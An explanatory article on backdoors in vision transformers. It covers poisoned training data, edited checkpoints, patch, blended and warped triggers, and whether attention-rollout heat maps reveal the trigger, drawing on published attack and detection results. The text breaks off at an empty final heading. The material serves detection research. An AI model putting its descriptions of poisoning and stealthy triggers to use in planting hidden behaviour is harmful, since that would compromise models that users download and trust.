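# Attention maps as evidence of backdoors in vision transformers, and what attention rollout can show of a hidden trigger

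## What is a backdoor in a vision transformer, and which images and models can be compared?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and repeatedly mixing information between them. It does this mixing using attention, a set of weights that it computes for each image. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network. The network classifies images normally unless they contain a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it return the answer the attacker chose.

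Anyone who has the model can read out its attention weights and draw them over the image as a heat map. Attention rollout, a common way to do this, multiplies the attention matrices of all layers into a single map. A trigger that can change the classification may also stand out on the map, depending on the trigger and on what the inspector compares the map with.

### One image through the network

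*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. Its Base model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a token, also a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds one more token, called CLS (short for "class"), which has no image content of its own and starts out the same for every image. Every token also receives a learned position vector, because otherwise the network could not distinguish the top left patch from the bottom right one.

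The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* by an inner product, and the higher the product, the more of token *j*'s value flows into token *i*. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, whose DeiT models share this design and turn up in many backdoor experiments, write the step for all tokens at once:

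$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and *d* is the length of a query, 64 in the Base model. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The resulting matrix, *A*, has 197 rows and 197 columns, and its entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of token *j*'s value in the weighted sum computed for token *i*. The relevant row for a heat map is the CLS token's. Without the CLS token's weight on itself, this row has 196 numbers, one per patch, which can be placed back on the 14 by 14 grid.

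Each layer does this in 12 parallel computations, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. The 12 layers therefore produce 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices for one image, and any single picture of "the attention" merges or discards most of them.

The layer joins the outputs of its heads, applies another linear map, and adds the result to what each token held before. That addition is a residual connection, and it lets a token carry its old content forward alongside the new. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes every token separately, again with a residual connection around it. After the last layer a linear classifier reads the final state of the CLS token, and only that, and outputs a score for each class. (Some vision transformers have no CLS token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got similar accuracy by averaging the patch tokens, once they had adjusted the learning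 rate.)

The MLP works on one token at a time, so the content of a patch can reach the CLS token only through attention. This is the best reason to look for triggers in attention. However, the weights in *A* only set how much of each value is included, while *V* carries the content. A trigger could in principle change *V* a great deal and *A* hardly at all, so it might not be visible in the attention weights.

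### How the backdoor gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the threat for convolutional networks in *BadNets*. The victim either pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. In their best-known example, a street-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

An attacker who doesn't control the training can still plant a backdoor through the data. People who train image models collect photographs from the web in bulk, and a small number of poisoned ones may be enough. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) added 600 poisoned training images, about 0.05% of the total, to ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

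The other main way to insert a backdoor is through the checkpoint, the file that holds a trained model's weights. Most users can't afford to train a large vision transformer from scratch, so they start from somebody else's checkpoint. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DetectViT* that a backdoor in such a file can survive fine-tuning, the shorter extra training that adapts a model to a new task. An attacker may also edit the weights directly. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that the training data may then hold no clear sign of the attack, and that cleaning the data does not help.

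A backdoored model can pass an accuracy test on held-out images with known labels, because none of those images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues assume that the user runs this test and rejects any model that falls short of a target accuracy. The ViT-Base that Subramanya and colleagues trained on clean data scored 79.09% on ImageNet's validation images, and its backdoored counterpart scored 79.04%. When they pasted the trigger onto images of the class under attack, the backdoored model gave 61.4% of them the attacker's label.

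### Triggers, and two meanings of "hidden"

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows the three common families of trigger on a single traffic sign: a square in the lower right corner, a Hello Kitty picture blended into the sign, and a warp too slight for a viewer to notice. A model with the matching backdoor classifies each altered sign as a 20 speed-limit sign.

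The square is a patch trigger. (The word is unfortunate, since the trigger has nothing to do with the patches into which the model cuts the image and need not line up with them.) In symbols, the attacker replaces an image *s* with

$$\tilde{s}=s\odot(1-m)+p\odot m$$

where *p* is the trigger pattern, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask *m* is 1 under the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used triggers of 30 by 30 pixels on 224-pixel images. A square of that size covers less than 2% of the picture and, depending on where it lands, overlaps between 4 and 9 of the 196 image patches.

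The same formula describes a blended trigger if the mask has a small constant value everywhere. Warping is different because it moves the image's own pixels, so there is no separate pattern to subtract. Blended and warped triggers are both distributed triggers, which means they spread over nearly the whole grid and a heat map has no single place to highlight. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) traced several attacks layer by layer and found that models process fixed patch triggers and stealthy distributed ones differently. Abbasi and colleagues list further types, including natural objects, such as a pair of glasses, and triggers that a generator tailors to each image.

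Backdoor attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned training images. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on a picture of, say, a dog and labels it "cat". The model learns to associate the trigger with "cat", but anyone who looks through the data will find a dog with a coloured square on it labelled "cat". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has the label a human would give it. Saha and colleagues start from a real picture of the target class and shift each pixel by less than 16 steps out of 255, which is hardly visible. They choose the shifts so that a network's internal features for the picture come close to its features for a picture of a different object with the trigger pasted on. Training on the shifted pictures ties the trigger to the target class, even though the trigger appears in none of them.

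In one sense, a trigger is "hidden" if it is missing from the training data, even if the attacker pastes a clearly visible square onto the image at test time. Saha and colleagues chose a visible trigger because they considered making the backdoor easy to set off more important than concealing the trigger then.

In the other meaning, the trigger is concealed in the test image. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction and reserves "invisible" for attacks that conceal the trigger in the input by warping or steganography. The standard example is *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran's warping attack (2021). They mixed 25 traffic-sign images with 25 warped copies, explained the attack to 40 people, and asked them which images were genuine. The participants misjudged 38.6% of the warped images. Guessing would give 50%, so the trigger is hard to see, but the paper's title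 overstates this by calling it "imperceptible". An attack with an invisible trigger need not use clean labels, because the attacker can also mislabel the warped training images.

The two meanings of "hidden" affect what an inspector can check with a heat map. If the trigger was hidden only during training, it is visible in the test image, and the inspector can check whether the hot spot falls on it. A warped image may produce no hot spot, and if it does produce one, the inspector can't confirm by eye that it marks a trigger.

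### Two comparisons

A heat map is hard to judge by itself because nobody knows in advance what it should look like. Someone who says that a backdoor "changes the attention" could be making either of two comparisons. Let *R*(*M*, *x*) be the map that model *M* produces on image *x*. Let *B* be the backdoored model and *C* a clean one, and let *x*′ be *x* with the trigger added.

The **between-image shift** is the change from *R*(*B*, *x*) to *R*(*B*, *x*′) when the same model is given two images. Measuring it requires the suspect image and a clean version without the trigger. An experimenter always has both, having made the triggered image from the clean one. Karayalçin and colleagues work with such pairs, though they compare the model's internal activations rather than attention, and they warn that the method is not a defence because it assumes full knowledge of the trigger. Someone guarding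 a real system has only the suspect image. The practical substitute for the clean version is a set of ordinary images that show what normal attention looks like. Huang and colleagues use 64 to 128, which need not resemble the images under test.

The **between-model shift** is the difference between *R*(*C*, *x*) and *R*(*B*, *x*) for the same image *x*, which may be clean or triggered. Measuring it requires a clean reference model, ideally with the same architecture and training apart from the poison, because any other difference between the models will also affect the maps. In a laboratory, the inspector can train this model separately. Someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely has such a model, and if she did, she could use it instead of the suspect one.

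The between-model shift can be zero even when the between-image shift is substantial. TrojViT, an attack on vision transformers, places the backdoor in the classification head, the last step, which turns the CLS token into class scores. According to Huang and colleagues, it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Every attention matrix in the backdoored model is then identical to the one in the clean original, so the between-model shift is exactly zero on any image, triggered or not. Yet Huang and colleagues' detector, which uses only attention weights, flagged most of TrojViT's triggered images, so the between-image shift must be substantial. The between-model shift is also zero for the ViT-Base of Subramanya and colleagues, who trained only the final linear layer.

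That example also shows what a between-image shift fails to prove. Since the attention matrices are the same in both models, TrojViT's trigger moves the clean model's attention by just as much. The shift belongs to the picture, and the planted weights contribute nothing to it. To isolate their contribution one needs four maps, the clean and the triggered image in each of the two models:

$$[R(B,x')-R(B,x)]-[R(C,x')-R(C,x)]$$

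This is zero for TrojViT, but it could have any value for an attack that alters the attention layers. An experiment that reports only the first bracket does not determine that value.

### Scoring the attack and the detector

Two percentages describe an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered images to which it gives the attacker's chosen label. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, measured both for a ViT after poisoning less than 10% of its training images, always with mislabelled examples.

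| Dataset | Patch trigger: clean accuracy | Patch trigger: attack success | Warped trigger: clean accuracy | Warped trigger: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.93 | 98.47 | 97.88 | 99.98 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.68 | 96.46 | 99.08 | 99.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 86.46 | 98.02 | 77.48 | 99.99 |

Doan and colleagues describe the backdoored models' clean accuracies as similar to those of benign models. That is hard to reconcile with the nine-point gap between the two backdoored models on TinyImageNet, where the warped trigger probably lowered accuracy somewhat. A user who has only one model would still not know which of the two accuracies to expect.

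These success rates are not comparable with the 61.4% that Subramanya and colleagues report, because they kept the trigger out of the training data, froze most of the network and counted only images from one source class per experiment.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both are needed, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. For given rates, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged images when triggers are rarer. Huang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 5.94% on TrojViT, in a test where 5% of the images carried the trigger. Out of 10,000 such images, the detector would catch 454 of the 500 triggered ones and raise about 564 false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 carried a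 trigger, it would catch about nine and raise nearly 600 false alarms.

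## How do attention rollout and head fusion produce a picture of where the model looks?

The simplest heat map uses the CLS token's row of attention weights in the last layer, because the classifier uses that layer's CLS output. That row is hard to interpret. In layer 1, a weight on token 87 is a weight on one image patch. By layer 12, eleven layers of attention have mixed information from other patches into token 87. A high weight on it means only that the CLS token drew on the information at that position, much of which may have come from elsewhere in the image.

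In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) describe the problem for language models, where the tokens stand for words. In a small transformer they trained, the raw weights showed a pattern only in the first couple of layers and were almost uniform above layer three. They proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input.

### Multiplying the layers

Attention rollout assumes that the attention weight between two tokens is the proportion of information that passes between them. Each path from the CLS token in the last layer to an input patch then contributes the product of the weights along it. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices sums these products over all paths, which gives the patch's total.

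The residual connections complicate this a little, because they let a token keep its old content. Let *X* hold the contents of all tokens and let *W* be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. With the residual connection, the layer outputs *X* + *WX*, or (*W* + *I*)*X*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Each row of *W* adds up to one, so each row of *W* + *I* adds up to two, and halving it gives the corrected matrix

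$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

The rollout up to layer *l* multiplies this matrix by the rollout of the layers below it:

$$\tilde{A}_l=A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1},\qquad \tilde{A}_1=A_1$$

For a 12-layer model the result is *A*<sub>12</sub>*A*<sub>11</sub>⋯*A*<sub>1</sub>, and its CLS row contains each input token's estimated share in the final CLS token. The developers of PyHealth, a software library for medical models, point out that these shares add up to one because each row of every corrected matrix does. A trigger can therefore gain share only if other tokens lose some.

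A model with two layers and three tokens (CLS, object and trigger) is small enough to work through by hand. In layer 1, the object token attends partly to the trigger, and its corrected row is (0, 0.7, 0.3). The other two tokens attend only to themselves, so their rows match the identity matrix. In layer 2, the corrected CLS row is (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). A map of the raw CLS attention in this last layer would show 0.9 on the object and 0.1 on the trigger.

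Rollout multiplies the CLS row by the matrix of layer 1:

$$0.5\,(1,0,0)+0.45\,(0,0.7,0.3)+0.05\,(0,0,1)=(0.5,\;0.315,\;0.185)$$

If we leave out the CLS token's share in itself and rescale the rest, the object gets 0.63 and the trigger gets 0.37. Most of the trigger's share (0.135 out of 0.185 before rescaling) reaches the CLS token through the object token. The raw map doesn't show this because it treats all of the object token's content as coming from the object.

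The object still has the larger share, but this depends on the 0.5 in the correction. If the residual connection has weight *r* and attention has weight 1 − *r*, the object's share in this example is 0.36 + 0.54*r* and the trigger's is 0.64 − 0.54*r*. The shares are equal when *r* is about 0.26, and below that the trigger is brighter. In a real network, the balance between the residual connection and attention varies by layer and token, but rollout uses 0.5 throughout. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of their "many simplifying assumptions", and there are known cases where rollout fails as an explanation.

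### From a row of numbers to a heat map

Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, give the remaining steps as a short program, which they run on a photograph that the model labels as a toucan. The program puts the row's patch entries back on the grid, divides them by the largest, and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. It then multiplies the photograph by the grid, so patches with a low share turn dark.

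Dividing by the largest number gives every map, including a clean image's, a patch at full brightness, even if that patch's share is barely higher than its neighbours'. It also gives each map its own scale. For example, a patch on the object might have the highest share on a clean image, 0.02. If the attacker adds a trigger whose patch gets 0.04, the object's patch fades to half brightness even if its share is still 0.02. Anyone measuring a shift between images or models should subtract the rows before dividing.

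Stretching the grid turns its squares into smooth blobs, which look more precise than they are because the grid still has only one number for every 16 by 16 pixels.

### What Abnar and Zuidema tested

Their main test was a grammatical task in which the model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the word that matters is "key", so the model should look there. The transformer had 6 layers with 8 heads each, used a CLS token to make its prediction, and was right 96% of the time.

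Abnar and Zuidema measured how much the model relied on each word by replacing the words one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They ranked the words of each sentence by this change and by the CLS token's attention, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 2,000 sentences, the correlation was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

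They also compared attention with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. They did this for the grammar model and, on 100 samples, for DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model adapted to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Their other proposal, attention flow (last row), treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that could flow from each word.

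| Final layer | Grammar model, word replacement | Grammar model, input gradients | DistilBERT, input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The often-cited rise from 0.29 to 0.71 is the most favourable of the three comparisons. The gain is much smaller against input gradients, and on DistilBERT none of the methods tracks the gradients closely enough to be useful. The results also vary considerably between sentences, with a spread of ±0.39 for raw attention and ±0.24 for rollout in the main test.

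In the same results, the first layer's raw attention had a correlation of 0.69 with word replacement, practically the same as rollout over all six layers. One plausible reason is that the tokens have not yet mixed when the first layer computes its weights. For this task, at least, rollout improved on the last layer's map but was not noticeably better than the first layer's.

None of this involved images, so the 0.71 shows only that rollout can find the words that decide a grammatical question in a small model. Whether it can find a trigger in a photograph has to be tested separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the method to images in their original ViT paper. As Gosthipaty and Paul quote them, they averaged the attention weights of a large ViT over all heads and multiplied the matrices of all layers.

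### Merging the heads

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads "for simplicity". They explain that following each head separately through the whole network would be wrong because every layer mixes the outputs of its heads before the next layer starts. Information that passes through head 3 in one layer can go on through any head in the next. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 12<sup>12</sup>, or about 8.9 trillion, ways to choose one head per layer. Averaging the heads in each layer and then multiplying the layers gives the same matrix as computing the rollout for every choice and averaging the results. To look at a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its matrix in one layer by the averaged rollout of the layers below.

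Averaging can dilute the trigger's effect on the map if only a few heads respond to it. Jacob Gildenblat's vit-explain, an open-source program that draws rollout maps for vision transformers, therefore offers three kinds of head fusion, which merge the heads of a layer by taking the mean, maximum or minimum of their weights, entry by entry. Subramanya and colleagues used this program to draw the maps of their backdoored models.

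Suppose a layer has four heads. In three of them, the CLS token gives an attention weight of 0.8 to the object, 0.1 to the trigger and 0.1 to a background patch. In the fourth, the trigger gets 0.8, and the object and the background patch get 0.1 each.

| Head fusion | Object | Trigger | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

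With the mean, the trigger appears as a spot less than half as bright as the object. With the maximum, the two are equally bright, and a viewer would be unlikely to miss the trigger. The minimum map is flat because it keeps only the attention that all heads share, and these heads attend to different places. All three maps come from the same model and image, so the fusion setting alone can determine whether a trigger is visible.

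A ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, which makes things worse for the mean. If one head in 12 attends to the trigger and the other 11 to the object, with the same weights as before, the trigger's mean falls to 0.158, not far above the background's 0.1. The maximum would still be 0.8. It is tempting to conclude that one should always use the maximum, but it lights up whatever any single head attends to, on clean images as well, and an inspector may then face many bright patches that have nothing to do with a trigger. (Some detectors avoid the choice by keeping the heads separate.)

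Changing the fusion rule changes the residual correction as well as how the heads are merged. In the example, the merged row adds up to 1 with the mean, 1.7 with the maximum and 0.3 with the minimum. After the program adds the identity matrix and rescales the row to sum to 1, the residual connection has a weight of 50% with the mean, 37% with the maximum and 77% with the minimum. As the two-layer model showed, that weight can change whether the object or the trigger ranks higher.

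### Throwing away the small weights

The other setting in vit-explain is the discard ratio, the share of weights in each merged matrix that the program sets to zero, smallest first, before multiplying. A visualiser on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, has a rollout function based on Gildenblat's and defaults to mean fusion and a discard ratio of 0.9. For a ViT-Base, the merged matrix has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries. At 0.9, the function sets 34,928 of them to zero and keeps 3,881, an average of about 20 per row.

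The average hides large differences between tokens, because the function ranks the entries of the whole matrix together. A token that concentrates its attention on a few others keeps most of it, while a token that spreads it evenly, at about 0.005 per entry, may lose all of it. The only entry the function always keeps is the CLS token's weight on itself, although according to a comment in the code it spares the CLS token. If the CLS token's attention is spread thinly in some layer, the function can remove all its weights on patches there, and the layer then passes the CLS row on without adding anything to it.

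Discarding low weights makes the picture cleaner, and people seem to set the ratio largely by eye. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used vit-explain with a ratio of 0.8 and describes an example map at 0.9 as "more crisp and informative". A crisper map may not help someone looking for triggers. In the example with four heads and mean fusion, discarding a third of the three weights removes the background, but discarding two thirds also removes the trigger. A distributed trigger that slightly raised the weights of many patches could vanish entirely, because the setting deletes small weights.

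Other programs have different defaults. Another rollout tool on Hugging Face, adapted from Abnar's code, takes the minimum across heads by default and discards nothing. Orobix's *vit_explainability* uses the mean and a discard ratio of 0.9, but by default it multiplies only four layers (the seventh, eighth, eleventh and twelfth in a ViT-Base) to limit GPU load. Because the first six layers are left out, the map is computed as if the tokens entering the seventh were still the original patches. This is a milder form of the problem rollout was meant to solve, and Orobix's documentation recommends using all the layers for the best maps.

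Implementations also differ in how they rescale the attention matrix, whose rows no longer add up to one after discarding. Gosthipaty and Paul's program, which doesn't discard anything, divides each row by its own sum. The Orobix code and the Hugging Face visualiser divide each *column* by the sum of the row with the same number, which is probably a slip. This has no effect if all the sums are one, as they are with mean fusion and nothing discarded. With mean fusion and a high discard ratio, the sums range from 0.5 to 1, so a single layer can favour one patch over another by up to a factor of two for no good reason. Two people reporting "attention rollout" on the same model and image may therefore have rather different maps.

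### Making the map depend on the class

Plain rollout produces the same map of an image for every class. Subramanya and colleagues object that such a map mixes information about different categories, so they used gradient rollout, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a chosen class score. The gradient measures how much the score would rise if that weight rose slightly, and it is negative if the score would fall.

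In Orobix's version, which spells out the steps, the program runs the image through the model, picks a class *c* (the predicted one, unless the user names another) and works backwards from its score *y<sub>c</sub>* to get a gradient for every attention weight in every head. For a layer with *H* heads it then computes

$$G=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial W_h}\odot W_h\right)$$

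where *W<sub>h</sub>* is the attention matrix of head *h*. The matrix *G* takes the place of the merged attention matrix, and the discarding, the identity matrix and the multiplication follow as before.

Gradient rollout can reveal a trigger that averaging the heads would hide. Suppose that in the four-head example the attacker's class score depends only on the head that attends to the trigger, with a gradient of 1 there and 0 in the other heads. Gradient rollout then gives the trigger 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and the object 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, so the trigger is eight times as bright. If the gradients are computed for the object's true class instead, they change, and the map may well show the object. For a triggered image, the choice of class therefore matters as much as the choice of fusion.

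The formula averages over the heads before it removes negative values. If a patch scores 0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another, the average is 0 and the patch stays dark on the map. Removing the negative value first would give an average of 0.3. The same choice exists for Grad-CAM, an older method from convolutional networks that also weights internal features by class gradients. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes both orders, and its comparisons on a ViT-Base show that the heat map can change substantially depending on the layer position of the features and how the gradients are weighted.

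Gradients have no fixed scale, while the identity matrix always has ones on its diagonal. If the entries of *G* are very small, the product over the layers is close to the identity matrix plus the sum of all the *G* matrices. The map then shows little more than the sum of the CLS token's direct attention in each layer, and it leaves out almost all of the indirect paths that rollout was designed to include.

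Gradient rollout can produce different maps for a clean and a backdoored model even when their attention weights are identical. Subramanya and colleagues kept the attention layers of their ViT-Base frozen and trained its final linear layer, so plain rollout gives the same map for both models on the same image. The gradient maps can differ because the gradient of a class score passes through that final layer.

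### Weighting whole heads

Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, use gradients more coarsely, giving each head a single weight. They argue that a plain average dilutes the heads that matter with the heads that don't. To compute a head's weight, they take the gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to all of the head's attention weights, then either add up their absolute values (the L1 version) or take the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). They divide each result by the total over all heads, so that the head weights add up to one, and multiply each head's attention matrix by its weight before the rollout.

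A head that strongly affects the attacker's class would therefore count for more than it does with the mean, without dominating the map as it can with the maximum. But absolute values and squares ignore the sign, so a head that pushes against the predicted class gets as much weight as one that supports it equally strongly. The printed algorithm also adds the identity matrix after each multiplication instead of before, which leaves out some of the paths that combine attention in one layer with the residual connection in another.

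Jo and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-Large they had adapted to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes. Average drop is the mean percentage by which the model's confidence falls when its input contains only what the map highlights, and average increase is the percentage of images on which its confidence rises instead. Insertion and deletion track the class probability as the experimenter adds or removes pixels according to the map.

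| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

Both versions beat plain rollout on all four measures, though only slightly on insertion. Grad-CAM, which doesn't multiply attention matrices, does better than either on average increase and deletion. Jo and colleagues used ordinary images and no backdoored models, so a map that is more faithful in their tests isn't necessarily better at exposing a trigger that only one or two heads respond to.

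## Does the picture point at a trigger that is a visible patch?

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier relied on to label an ordinary photograph, so there is no correct heat map to compare a computed one with. A backdoor makes such a comparison possible, because when an experimenter pastes the trigger onto an image, the model switches to the attacker's label. Nothing else in the image has changed, so the trigger must have caused the switch, and a map that explains the new label should be brightest there.

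In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this idea to test heat maps. They planted backdoors in 36 convolutional networks, using square triggers of 20, 40 or 60 pixels and others that differed in colour, shape or texture. They then applied seven heat-map methods to 100 ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the brightest region of each map and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the trigger, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They also filled the box with pixels from the original photograph and counted how often the network then returned the right label.

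The maps often missed the trigger. In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a harvester with a bright yellow square in the corner as a "tench" (a fish), but the map highlights the hay instead of the square. LIME, a method that hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes, was the best at restoring the right label, but its average IoU did not exceed 0.70 on any of the networks.

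Lin and colleagues did not test transformers. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, later ran a similar test on nine attribution methods, but did not include attention rollout. They also objected that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction. For instance, a pasted square hides whatever was underneath it, which could change the prediction by itself.

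### A trigger the model never saw in training

In a 2022 preprint, Subramanya and colleagues were the first to measure whether a vision transformer's heat map highlights the trigger. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, extended the experiment. Clean versions of its models gave the attacker's label to 0% of the triggered images, so the objection that the patch changes the label just by hiding part of the object has little force here.

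They used the clean-label attack of Saha and colleagues, in which the 30 by 30 pixel trigger appears in none of the training images, and trained only the final linear layer. They expected this to make the trigger harder to find than one that is visible in the training images. They repeated the attack for ten randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet classes, such as lighter and bee, where a successful attack makes the model label a lighter as a bee when the trigger is present. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each model's average covers about 500 triggered images.

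For each image, they computed a heat map for the class the model predicted, using gradient rollout for models with attention and Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. They summed the heat over a sliding window to find the hottest small region, covered it with a black square the size of the trigger, and ran the model again. If the square landed on the trigger, the backdoor should stop working.

The test covered three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50) and three models with attention: ViT-Base, CaiT (a deeper vision transformer) and PatchConv (a convolutional network that uses attention only at the end, to pool its features). The IoU values come from the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*.

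| Model | IoU of black square and trigger | Attack success before blocking (%) | Attack success after blocking (%) | Clean accuracy before blocking (%) | Clean accuracy after blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.59 | 58.95 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.67 | 55.37 |
| ResNet50 | 0.039 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.94 | 63.53 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.04 | 76.94 |
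| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.26 | 76.00 |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.72 | 74.20 |

An IoU of 0.47 is a good result for such a small target. Two 30-pixel squares have that IoU when one is 6 pixels to the right of the other and 6 pixels lower. A black square placed at random would average roughly 0.015, so ViT-Base does about 30 times better than chance, while ResNet50 is not far above it. However, an average of 0.47 could come from near misses on every image, or from perfect hits on 47% of the images and complete misses on the rest.

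Failed attacks may distort the comparison between models. The map explains the predicted class, so when an attack fails, the map should usually highlight the real object instead of the trigger. If the averages include failed attacks, a model that resists the backdoor gets a low IoU even when its maps are correct. The attack failed on 65% of ResNet50's triggered images and on only 18% of CaiT's. But failed attacks can't explain the whole gap between models. Even if every failed attack contributed an IoU of zero, the average over the successful ones would be about 0.77 for ViT-Base, 0.35 for VGG16 and 0.11 for ResNet50.

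Blocking also gives a more direct answer than IoU, because it tests whether the black square disables the trigger. On ViT-Base, attack success fell in all ten class pairs. The largest drop, from 84% to 6%, was for electric locomotives that the attacker wanted classified as tiger beetles. The weakest result was for mountain bikes and iPods, where 30% of the attacks still worked. Blocking also raised ViT-Base's accuracy on the triggered images from 21.4% to 66.0%, compared with 77.4% for the same classes with no trigger and no black square.

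CaiT has the highest IoU, but after blocking, attacks on it still succeed nearly twice as often as attacks on ViT-Base. Blocking stopped about 62% of the successful attacks on CaiT and 73% of those on ViT-Base, so a better-placed square did not mean a proportionally better defence. The uncovered part of the trigger may have been enough for the attack to work on CaiT. Lin and colleagues found that a few remaining trigger pixels could still cause the wrong answer in their convolutional networks.

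### Why did the convolutional networks do so badly?

On ResNet50, blocking the hottest region made the attack slightly more successful on average, and success rose in seven of the ten class pairs. The black square probably hid the object and left the trigger in place. For mountain bikes, blocking reduced accuracy on clean images from 74% to 38%, and raised the attack's success on images with the trigger from 42% to 62%.

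Subramanya and colleagues tried two alternatives to Grad-CAM on ResNet18, Score-CAM and FullGrad, and attack success stayed between 42% and 43.2% with all three methods. They conclude from this that convolutional networks cannot localise the patch, whatever the explanation method.

That conclusion is too broad. Lin and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on images that showed the trigger, and the region Grad-CAM highlighted covered the whole trigger. For squares of 20 and 40 pixels in the corner of the image, filling that region with the original pixels restored the right label every time. The region was often much too large, however, and for the 20-pixel square the IoU was only 0.16. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps have worked on convolutional networks when the training data showed the trigger. Their result therefore concerns networks whose training data did not show the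 trigger and whose inner layers the attack did not change.

The PatchConv result is also hard to explain by architecture alone. The model is almost entirely convolutional, yet its attention map localised the trigger well enough to cut attack success from 38.4% to 14.4%. The result may depend on whether the model pools its features with attention that an inspector can read out. The experiment can't separate this from the other differences between the models, because it never applied the same heat-map method to both groups.

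The scoring is also strict, because it counts only the hottest region. In one ResNet50 example in the 2022 preprint, the trigger lights up but the main object is hotter, so the black square lands in the wrong place. A person looking at the map might have noticed the second hot spot. But Grad-CAM maps can mislead even an inspector who looks at everything above a threshold. *MISA* (2021) applied the rule of Februus, an earlier defence, which treats all regions with a heat above 0.8 as the trigger. In the example it shows, the rule selected ordinary features of the image and missed the main part of the trigger.

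### What the black square costs

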